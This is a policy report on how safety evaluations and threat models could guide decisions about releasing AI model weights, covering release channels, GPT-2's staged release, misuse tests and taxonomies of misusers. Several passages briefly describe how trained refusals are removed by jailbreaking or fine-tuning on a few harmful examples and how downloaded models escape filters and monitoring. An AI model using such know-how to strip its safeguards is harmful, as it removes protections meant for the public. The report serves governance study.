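# Safety evaluations and threat models as the basis for rules on sharing AI models

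## What is decided when an AI model is shared?

The developer of an AI model chooses how widely to share it. A company can keep a model on its own servers, let customers use it over the internet, give access only to partners it has checked, or publish the model's files for anyone to download. A model that helps a security team find flaws in its own software may also help a criminal find flaws in someone else's, and only some ways of sharing let the developer step in afterwards. Safety evaluations and threat models can inform the choice. Safety evaluations test what a model can do and how well its protections hold. Threat models describe who might cause which harm with a model, by what steps and with what resources.

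Developers have no agreed standard for using safety evaluations or threat models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, wrote that the field had no overarching standard for responsible release and no body that could form a consensus on one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still see no consensus on how to manage the risks of models that anyone can download. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes such models and so has a stake in how their risks are managed.

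### Weights, and what "open" means

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The numbers that determine the result are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 744 billion.

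Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without asking permission, and can also alter it. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open models under a 2023 presidential order, describes the usual ways to alter one. Users can fine-tune a model (train it further on new data), quantise it (store its weights less precisely to save memory), prune it (remove some of its weights), or merge it with other models. These changes typically take far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch.

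An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Open source is a stricter term, though people often use it for these models. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) notes that many downloadable models come without training code or documented data. A model's licence can also fail to meet the definition. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, the licence of GLM-5.3 provides for a security review by Z.ai of certain companies that sell the model as a service, once their revenue passes a set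 level.

An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data, which hinders auditors more than misusers. A misuser needs the weights and the code to run them, and the release includes both. An auditor needs the training data to find out what the model learned from.

### Six channels, and what the developer keeps

Solaiman describes release as a gradient from systems that nobody outside the developer can access to systems whose components are all public. The developer gives up its powers at different points between these two extremes.

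| Channel | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or only an announcement | All use, by its own staff | Everything | Everything |
| Hosted service | A website or app that takes inputs and returns outputs | Accounts, inputs and outputs | The model and its filters, at any moment | Any account, or the whole service |
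| Programming interface (API) | A connection for their own software, sometimes with limited fine-tuning | Requests and answers, but little of the product around them | The same, plus caps on the number of requests | Any customer's access |
| Vetted access | Fuller use of a hosted model, for people the developer has checked | The same, and who the users are | The same | Any partner's access |
| Gated download | The weights, after approval | Who received the file from the developer | Later versions only | Future downloads, but no existing copy |
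| Public weights | The weights, with no check | Public traces, such as modified versions that users post | Later versions only | No existing copy |

The biggest change comes between vetted access and gated download, when the developer starts handing over the model file. Solaiman argues that gating a download still creates a barrier, but the developer cannot tell whether an approved user has passed the weights to somebody else. Even a plan to delay publishing the weights can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

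People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running even a reduced-precision version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own machines takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. This keeps casual users from running the largest models on their own hardware, but they can still rent computers or use smaller models that run on a single processor. The cost is as much an obstacle for a university department as for a criminal.

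### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

A hosted model can have two kinds of protection. Some are built into the weights when the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or removes hazardous texts from the training data. Others are added around the model, such as software that screens inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and watermarks that label text or images as machine-made.

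Only the safeguards trained into the weights come with a download. A filter is a separate program on the developer's server, so a person who runs the model at home does not run the filter. The developer can publish the filter with the weights but cannot make anyone use it. Monitoring and identity checks also stop working, because requests no longer reach the developer. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain them, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's trained refusals. One capable team can then post the altered copy for users who lack the skill to retrain the model themselves.

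Hosted models can also be misused. NTIA points out that users get around the refusals of closed models with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaking) or by fine-tuning through a programming interface. But a provider that notices this can block the account and fix the model for every customer at once. If the weights are published, a fix reaches only users who choose to install it, which people misusing the model have no reason to do.

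### Publication is final

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who already have the weights can share them by other means. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point to shut down.

By contrast, a developer that starts with a hosted service can still publish the weights later. This asymmetry gives a developer who is unsure a good reason to begin with the step it can reverse. Waiting may still be the wrong choice, because users go without whatever the weights would have let them do, and a rival may publish a similar model in the meantime.

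Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so, as NTIA observes, evidence of a risk serious enough to justify withholding a model's weights might appear only after the weights are released. Testing before release is an attempt to get at least some of that evidence earlier.

### What open weights make possible

Miller and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, studied how access to model weights benefits research. They reviewed about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mention one of eight open model families, and found 258 that needed access to weights. They sorted the uses of models into eight kinds. Five were possible only with weights, including compressing models, combining them, and continuing their general training. Two more, fine-tuning and examining a model's internal workings, mostly required weights. The eighth, prompting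 (sending inputs and reading outputs), did not require weights, and it was almost the only use in a comparison set of 137 papers that used closed models. The sample is too selective to measure how much science as a whole gains, but it shows which experiments researchers cannot run through a hosted service. Some of these matter for safety, because researchers who want to trace why a model behaves as it does need to look at its internals. They also need the model to stay the same, and developers of closed models sometimes retire the version that a published finding depends on.

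Sharing a model's weights also allows outside scrutiny. Auditors can compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour, and security testers can attack the model with the same tools that real attackers would use.

Running a model on one's own machines has other benefits. A hospital or bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. Groups whose language the large companies neglect can train a model further on their own texts. Small firms can build products without paying to train a model, so the few companies that can afford training face more competition. Local copies also keep working when a provider, or its government, cuts off a service. Invezz (2026), an investment news site, reported that the US government had ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models in June 2026. Users abroad would then benefit from having a file that nobody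 can revoke, although people concerned about misuse worry about that same property.

Computer security is the clearest example of how sharing a model can both help and harm. Defenders can adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to a break-in, but attackers who download the model get the same capabilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, which found GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities.

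Some of these gains do not require fully public weights. Vetted researchers can study a model under controlled access, which Tse and colleagues think preserves many of the benefits. Miller and colleagues are less optimistic about how this works in practice. Companies could give outsiders much deeper access to closed models, but they have reason to limit it because they worry about intellectual property and revenue.

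### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It released a much smaller version with 117 million parameters (later recounted as 124 million). OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

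Reactions differed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but objected to hints of danger without evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that although Photoshop had also made fakery possible, fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

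OpenAI then released the model in steps, with a medium version in May, a version with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes the gaps between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew larger. OpenAI could not take back a version once it was released, so staging only allowed it to withhold the larger versions that remained.

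OpenAI had real evidence about GPT-2, but nobody had decided beforehand what it would have to show to justify releasing the full model. In August, OpenAI reported work by its partners at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious. In November, it had new Cornell figures that gave the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. The small gap made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Both readings are reasonable. They differ because OpenAI compared the model with a newspaper in August and with its own predecessor in November, and there was no rule for which comparison should count.

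Detection also fell short of what OpenAI had expected to need. In August the company thought that a working detector of machine-written text would probably have to be at least 99.9% accurate. The detector it released in November, together with the full model's weights, caught about 95% of that model's text, which OpenAI itself considered too low for the detector to work alone. Partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had meanwhile shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak reassurance for a model that people run on their own computers, and the company conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. By August it had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so the decision was not wholly in its hands.

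The delay had a price as well as a purpose. Of the 100 GPT-2 papers that Miller and colleagues reviewed, 49 needed the weights.

### What a sharing guideline has to answer

In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Vetted security partners got access first. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August with a model card that, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai itself measured the danger, judged its own precautions and chose the release date.

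A guideline that several developers could follow would have to say which model it covers. If users can retrain the model, the versions they make matter as well as the one the company tested. The guideline would also have to name the channel through which the model is shared, since evidence that is good enough for a hosted service with filters may be far too weak for a download. Tse and colleagues think it is often more useful to ask which channel suits a model than whether to release it at all. Finally, the guideline would have to specify which tests to use as evidence, what to assume about people who might misuse the model, what to compare the results with, and what result would stop a release. GPT-2's release involved partners and studies but lacked most of these specifications.

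The guideline would also have to specify who decides. OpenAI and Z.ai each ran their own process and chose who saw the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose which people and organisations get early access, because an auditor who gets access from the developer may fear losing it after an unflattering report.

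## Why would sharing rules need agreed tests and stated threat models?

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to run more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models people could already use, and published the weights. Within weeks the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel acknowledge that both companies may have judged their models safe, but point out that outsiders can only take their word for it. *Beyond the Binary* (2025), a longer report by the same three researchers at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the general problem that one company can publish, after minimal evaluation, a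 model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

A developer can't undo the publication of a model, so it has to judge the release on evidence it gathers beforehand. Much of that evidence comes from misuse tests, whose results mean little unless the tester states who the misuser is, what that person is trying to do, and what resources they have. Developers who assume different misusers, or compare their models with different baselines, can all report "low risk" and mean different things by it. Regulators can therefore treat similar releases alike only if developers use the same tests and assumptions, or at least disclose the ones they use.

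### Evidence before release

In the Tsinghua University master's project *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that open-weight developers have the most urgent need to state their assumptions about who might misuse their models, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

Tests may not be able to supply enough evidence before release, though. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. This remark, which Zhang quotes, is a problem for anyone who wants to base release decisions on tests, because a developer that waited for proof of safety would never release a model.

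But a developer can make a better decision with incomplete evidence than with none. If a test reveals a danger, the developer has a reason to withhold the weights while it still can. A model's failures can also be informative. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* that a model which clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed under real conditions. Krueger's point is a reason not to treat a good result as a guarantee, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing before release.

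### Dangerous in whose hands?

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that testers start with the decision they want to inform, then describe the threat, identify which ability the misuser would need from the model, and finally set the level at which that ability becomes dangerous. Its example is an official who wants to know whether an AI system would enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. These developers would need the model to supply security expertise. If the official were worried about professional hackers instead, a test of basic security knowledge would reveal very little, because the hackers already have that knowledge.

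Resources matter as much as skill. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. An attacker who tries five times has about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵), and one who tries a hundred times has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A tester who reports only one of these figures is assuming something about the attacker's patience and budget. Zhang raises this question about the number of attempts, and cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text. The right assumption also depends on the kind of harm, because a hacker usually notices when an attack has worked, whereas a novice with a hundred laboratory protocols may have no way to tell which one is good.

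A model's test score doesn't depend on who might use the model. A developer can report that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly without mentioning any misuser. But to say that the model is safe to publish, the developer needs some idea of which potential misusers lack that knowledge and what else they would need to cause harm.

### Two findings of "low risk"

Developers that use different baselines or recruit different participants are each measuring, in Zhang's phrase, "a delta against a different zero". Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can complete a hazardous task with a search engine, 30 with an existing open-weight model, and 33 with a new one. A developer that compares the new model with the search engine finds 23 additional successes. A developer that compares it with the existing model finds three, and may call the added risk low. Another developer may also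 call a different model's added risk low because it recruited experts, who hardly needed help.

Developers' published policies differ in the misusers they describe. Zhang collected these descriptions from the safety policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. For cyberattacks, Amazon describes a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Magic, a smaller developer, also describes an undergraduate-level attacker, but assumes this person has three months and $1 million worth of computing. Four of the twelve describe no misuser for either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

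Investors face a similar problem. Rating agencies score companies on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and investors use the scores to choose investments. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two agencies' scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they have no such relation. Credit ratings, which assess how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at 0.99.

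Berg and colleagues then sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in what the agencies covered, such as whether they considered lobbying, explained 38% of it. Differences in how they measured the same thing explained 56%. One agency might judge a company's labour practices by staff turnover, for instance, and another by the number of court cases against it. Differences in the weight agencies gave each category explained only 6%.

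Zhang cites the 38% as a warning of what happens when organisations each choose their own list of attributes. The 56% is less helpful to Zhang's proposal for a common vocabulary for describing misusers. Two developers could agree on the same novice with the same budget and still get different results, because one sets the model multiple-choice questions and the other watches novices use it at a laboratory bench. Nobody knows whether the proportions would be similar for AI, but nothing in the study suggests that agreeing on the misuser would be enough.

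Misuse tests ought to agree better than ESG ratings do, because ESG ratings partly reflect the raters' values, whereas whether a novice can complete a dangerous procedure is a matter of fact. But Berg and colleagues could measure the disagreement among ESG ratings because all six agencies had rated the same companies and opened their indicators to the researchers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that AI developers often report results from private tests with little documentation, so outsiders may not be able to tell how far two developers disagree.

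### Stating the assumptions first

When researchers in medicine and economics measure many outcomes in a trial, they face a related temptation to report whichever looks best. A pre-analysis plan is meant to prevent this. Before they know the results, the researchers write down what they will measure and how they will analyse it. Readers can then check the published analysis against the plan.

Zhang wants AI developers to do the same with their assumptions about misusers. In its safety policy, a developer would describe the misusers it is concerned about. It would then design its tests to match and explain the match in each model's documentation. An independent body would audit both documents and file the descriptions in a public registry, dated to prove they came before the results. The registry would be based on the American Economic Association's registry of trials. Under this plan, OpenAI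 would have had to explain why it changed what it compared GPT-2 with between August and November 2019.

McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society, offer a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability. Developers would state the threat model behind each test and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying ability. They would also state what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they had registered those conditions in advance. The checklist covers only reporting, so a developer could follow it fully and still run a poor test, though readers would be more likely to notice.

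Organisations often have good reasons to make different assumptions about who might misuse a model. A protein-design model and a coding assistant are useful to different criminals, and a government may know about threats that a company does not. Zhang replies that a common format is meant to bring disagreements about threats into the open, so organisations can use it without agreeing. If a developer thinks only trained biologists could misuse its model, it can say so, and critics can then dispute that assumption instead of guessing what the developer meant by "low risk".

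Some variety in threat models may even be useful. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes searching for failures within a stated threat model, which automated tools do well, from discovering kinds of harm that nobody has listed yet. If every developer tested against one official list of threats, fewer people would have a reason to look for others. The note recommends that anyone who releases a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) state which languages, jurisdictions and uses it leaves out, since readers cannot otherwise judge whether the gaps matter.

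A developer that must disclose its threat model can still assume a misuser who poses little threat, such as an amateur with only an afternoon to spend. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore proposes that developers justify their assumptions as well as state them, and that regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also believe that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. Taken literally, their rule would stop a great deal of work on AI, which few governments seem likely to accept. A rule about sharing could instead require the developer to keep the model on its own servers until it has a better justification.

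Publishing a threat model could also help people who want to misuse AI by showing them which routes experts consider most promising. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers leave such details out of the public report if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. *Publish Your Threat Models! The benefits far outweigh the dangers* (2025) argues more strongly for publication.

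### Small developers and the cost of testing

A large company can afford extensive testing more easily than a start-up or a university group can. If everyone had to run the same tests, some small developers might stop publishing weights, and the large companies would face less competition.

Under proportionality, a general principle of European Union law, an official measure must be suitable (it serves its aim), necessary (no lighter measure would work equally well) and balanced (its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit). Mougan and colleagues apply this principle to the tests that EU law has required from providers of the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2025. Several of them work at the European AI Office, but they write in a personal capacity.

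Their example is a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three tests of that ability:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap to run. It shows the model the stretch of code where testers have planted a flaw, so success is only weak evidence of danger, but failure is informative.
- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work and covers more stages of an attack. Testers have to set up several connected systems to run it.
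- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the firmest statistics. It also appears to cost the most.

A regulator could ask for the cheap test first and require the others only if there were signs of higher risk. Developers of any size would then have to do little testing if their models were weak. For a downloadable model, even the cheap test would have to account for the possibility that users will train it further.

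Small developers would not always face lighter requirements. Mougan and colleagues would take account of a provider's size, capacity and method of distributing the model, and they list open availability among the early signs of risk. A small laboratory that publishes the weights of a very capable model could therefore ask for leniency because of its size, even though open release calls for stricter requirements. The stricter requirements should apply, because the harm that people can do with downloaded weights does not depend on the developer's size. Mougan and colleagues admit that regulators still have no established method for comparing how informative different tests are, or for weighing that information against the burden of testing.

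Disclosure takes much less work than testing. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template for it, and a university group that has run only one test can still state which threat actors it considered.

### The benefits that misuse tests leave out

Misuse tests provide evidence about the risks of sharing a model, but not the benefits. Özcan and colleagues want strict conditions on the release of advanced models, yet they also acknowledge the benefits of open weights. To quantify those benefits, they have to use figures from related subjects, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run. An official who has detailed hacking scores but only an indirect estimate of economic benefit may well give the scores too much weight.

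Better misuse tests could make this imbalance worse. Proportionality, as Mougan and colleagues apply it, does not correct it, because they weigh the burden of a test against the information it provides and leave out the benefits of releasing the model. One answer is to examine the benefits as carefully as the risks. A developer that wants to publish weights would say who would benefit, compared with what alternative, and whether those people could get the same benefit through vetted access. McCaslin and colleagues expect good documentation to protect against excessive caution as well as recklessness, but it will do so only if its readers also have evidence of what they would lose by refusing release.

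Consistency cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who banned every open-weight release would be treating all developers alike.

### One set of tests for everyone?

Disclosure would only expose differences in how developers measure the same ability, while a common set of tests could remove them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that countries cooperate on shared test conditions, a common way of presenting results, and jointly developed benchmarks.

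The researchers who documented the confusion among ESG ratings oppose the equivalent step in their own field, which is to standardise the ratings. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that this would make an imperfect measure permanent, encourage companies to manipulate it, and discourage research into better ones. They would instead standardise the data that companies disclose, require the agencies to explain their methods, and develop shared categories so that users can compare the ratings. Agencies would then agree on the facts but still interpret them differently.

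These objections apply at least as strongly to AI tests. Tests go out of date quickly, because once most models do well on a test, it no longer distinguishes between them. Developers also have an incentive to train for any test that determines whether they can release a model. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that companies have tried several versions of a model to get a better score on general benchmarks, and recall how Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

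One part of the argument about ratings does not apply to AI models, because investors with different values can choose agencies that share them, whereas the victim of a cyberattack had no say in which test the developer used. This is a good reason to want a common minimum, perhaps a few cheap screening tests that an outside body replaces as models improve, but a much weaker reason to make one fixed set of tests decide every release.

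The case for requiring developers to disclose their assumptions about misusers is stronger. Disclosure does not depend on finding the right test and puts little burden on small developers, and a clear description of the assumed misuser remains useful after the test is obsolete. Disclosure matters most for major open-weight developers, but they have done the least of it. In April 2026, Zhang found that developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not published any account of the misusers they were guarding against.

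## What must a threat model state?

A threat model must state what a potential misuser can already do, what the AI model would contribute, and what other obstacles the misuser would face. Without these details, a claim such as "A novice might build a weapon with our model" is too vague to test.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks developers to identify four things before they train a model. These are who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's abilities bear on each task, and the harm itself. To estimate the risk, developers should then consider the misusers' motives and number, the tools they already have, and existing barriers. Together, these make six parts:

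- the actor, with the skills, money, equipment and time available
- the actor's goal
- the steps that lead to harm
- the steps at which the model would help
- the defences that already exist
- the scale of the harm, which depends on how many people might try as well as on the damage one of them could do

The steps matter because a misuser usually has to complete all of them, and a model may help with only a few. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a misuser would succeed at them 90%, 90% and 1% of the time. The whole attack succeeds about 0.8% of the time. If a model makes both easy steps certain, that rises to only 1%, but if it raises success at the hard step from 1% to 10%, the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. Tse and colleagues therefore emphasize "bottleneck capabilities", the abilities that most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm. A developer that has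 not written out the steps can't tell whether its test measures a bottleneck or something misusers could have done anyway.

Security specialists already have good descriptions of the steps in a cyberattack. The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to carrying out the attacker's goal. Zhang points out that such descriptions are based on past attacks, so they are less useful for anticipating people who have not acted yet.

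### A rare catastrophe and a common abuse

The six parts look very different for a biological attack and for sexual images that someone makes of a real person without consent.

| Part | Biological attack | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Someone with scientific training, or someone who hopes a model can replace it | Almost anyone with a photograph of the victim |
| Goal | Mass casualties or terror | Humiliation, gratification or blackmail |
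| Steps to harm | Many, including physical work | Few, all on a computer or phone |
| Where a model helps | Planning and solving problems, while people still do the physical work | Making the image, which is nearly the whole task |
| Existing defences | Controls on materials, the difficulty of laboratory work, public health services | Laws, and platforms that remove images after someone posts them |
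| Scale | Very few attempts, each with possibly thousands of victims | Very many attempts, each usually with one victim |

NIST lists the images among current harms and biological weapons among potential future ones. A developer worried about the images can therefore look at what people already do with similar models. For a biological attack, it has to rely much more on expert judgement and the history of weapons programmes.

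The number of potential misusers also matters differently for each threat. Few people want to start an epidemic, so a threat model for a biological attack should describe closely who could succeed only with an AI model's help. For faked images, the main effect of the technology is that people who could never have edited a photograph convincingly now can, so the developer needs an estimate of how many more people would make them, rather than a detailed portrait of one typical misuser.

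Testers have to use substitute tasks because acting out either harm in full would be dangerous or unethical. For tests of safeguards, NIST recommends substitutes that are at least as easy to carry out as the real harm, so that a failure on the substitute gives some reassurance.

### Six attributes of a misuser

Zhang's common vocabulary for describing misusers is a taxonomy of six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. A misuser's profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute. Zhang drew the attributes from earlier work on cyberattacks, biological risk, weapons of mass destruction and the theft of AI models.

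| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts in existing interfaces. Intermediate: runs a model independently. Advanced: builds tools and workflows around models. Expert: alters the weights. Pioneer: makes breakthroughs | STIX 2.1, a standard language for sharing information about cyber threats |
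| Prior domain knowledge (expertise in the harmful field, without AI) | Uninformed: has no relevant knowledge. Aware: knows concepts and can follow protocols. Educated: has some expertise and can plan. Skilled: works and solves problems alone. Authoritative: has mastered the field and innovates | Research on how people acquire skills and on weapons programmes |
| Organisational capacity | Siloed: one to four people who do everything. Group: about 4–12 with an informal leader. Specialised: 12–30 with defined roles. Structured: 30–100 under central command. Institutional: 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members | A study of 254 cases from the Global Terrorism Database, 1970–2007 |
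| Operational infrastructure (what the actor can already use) | General: public resources. Privileged: restricted resources that someone else controls. Dedicated: the actor's own purpose-built facilities. Extensive: large, sustained facilities | Constraints of access, control and scale, partly from the Diamond Model, a method for analysing computer break-ins |
| Financial capacity (what the actor could buy) | Minimal: under $1,000. Low: up to $50,000. Moderate: up to $1 million. High: up to $10 million. Substantial: above that | Costs of past attacks, checked against current prices |
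| Time horizon (including preparation) | Impulsive: under a day. Expedient: up to a week. Deliberate: up to a month. Sustained: up to six months. Enduring: longer | US terrorism cases and records of computer intrusions |

The tiers for domain knowledge separate facts that people can write down from tacit knowledge, the know-how gained through practice. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose research Zhang uses, identified tacit knowledge as a binding constraint on weapons programmes. A person who has read everything about a subject but never done the work therefore belongs in a middle tier.

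The financial tiers are based on real but patchy evidence. Nearly all of the forty jihadist plots in a study of Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its nerve gas programme. Zhang calls the highest tier preliminary because few cases exist.

The evidence on time is weaker still. Only 272 of the 1,360 cases in the terrorism dataset have usable dates. For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stay in a system before being detected, which was a median of 14 days in 2025. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism figures measure preparation while Mandiant's measure the intrusion itself, and treats both as rough guides.

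Zhang developed the taxonomy as a master's project and judged that it met thirteen published criteria for a useful taxonomy, including conciseness and comprehensiveness. However, Zhang reports no trial in which developers or testers used it. Nobody yet knows whether two people reading the same description of a misuser would choose the same tiers.

The taxonomy also doesn't specify which misusers developers should worry about. Its tiers allow 12,500 profiles, more than any developer could test. In its draft, NIST helps by asking developers to document how they chose their profiles and why they think the coverage is adequate.

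Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A person who makes sexual images of others without their consent would fall into the lowest tiers of nearly every attribute. That would be accurate but not very informative, since the taxonomy doesn't record how many people do this. It also leaves out motive, so developers have to state the number of people and their motives separately.

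### One scale or six?

RAND, a US research organisation, ranks attackers on a single scale. It published its five categories in 2024 to help AI companies protect their weights from theft:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who make an opportunistic attempt
3. criminal syndicates and insiders
4. leading cyber-capable institutions on a standard operation
5. the most capable of these institutions on a top-priority operation

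Zhang summarises the second category of attacker as one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment. Each category has all the capabilities of the ones below it, so a company can choose the strongest attacker it wants to keep out and look up the matching level of security. RAND has since used the same scale for protecting the research insights behind AI models.

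A single scale of attacker capability suits theft because a defence that stops a strong attacker should usually stop a weaker one too, but it suits misuse less well. It makes little sense to rank a biologist with no money against a wealthy criminal with no scientific training, since each would need different help from a model. Even for theft, RAND calls its scale a simplification. Its third category includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the feasibility scores represent whichever of them is most capable of a given attack.

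The people who would steal a model may also differ from those who would misuse it. In its safety policy, Google DeepMind describes the people who would gain most from help with weapons of mass destruction as having low to medium resources, and considers them unlikely to be as serious a threat to its weights as RAND's third category of attackers. This argument is reasonable for a model kept on a company's own servers, but if the company published the weights, the same people could download them.

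### How twelve developers describe misusers

Of the twelve developers' safety policies that Zhang reviewed, some describe the attacker fairly exactly and others don't describe one at all. Magic's description is the most exact, specifying an undergraduate-level attacker with three months and $1 million of computing. But it leaves out the attacker's equipment and skill with AI models, and the budget falls exactly on the line between Zhang's Moderate and High tiers.

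Other developers specify one attribute and leave the rest open. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic describes people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, but its policies do not describe who might misuse a model for cyberattacks. Microsoft says an expert in weapons-related fields has a PhD-level education, but it does not define the "low-skilled actor" it refers to in cyberattacks. Meta refers to a "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" without saying how much money or skill that means. For cyberattacks, it instead describes the difficulty of the task, which would take a team of human experts a month or more. In places, OpenAI refers only to "terrorists" and "professional hackers".

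In their policies, Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI do not describe a misuser for either kind of threat. They may have done so in internal documents or in reports on particular models, but outside readers cannot check from the policies whether the companies' tests match the people they are worried about.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found similar gaps when they scored twelve developers' policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for identifying risks, which includes modelling how harm would occur, was 16%. A developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in this area would have scored 47%, so companies could improve considerably by copying each other. Most policies scored near zero for commitments to look for unknown risks.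 The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, which may be more or less than what they do.

### Two misusers, two tests

Zhang uses two profiles to show how the actor's description affects the test. One is a radicalised graduate researcher trained in microbiology, who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory. This person has several months but less than $1,000. The other is a group of five criminals who want money quickly. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, reasonable skill with AI, little knowledge of their target and no more than a week.

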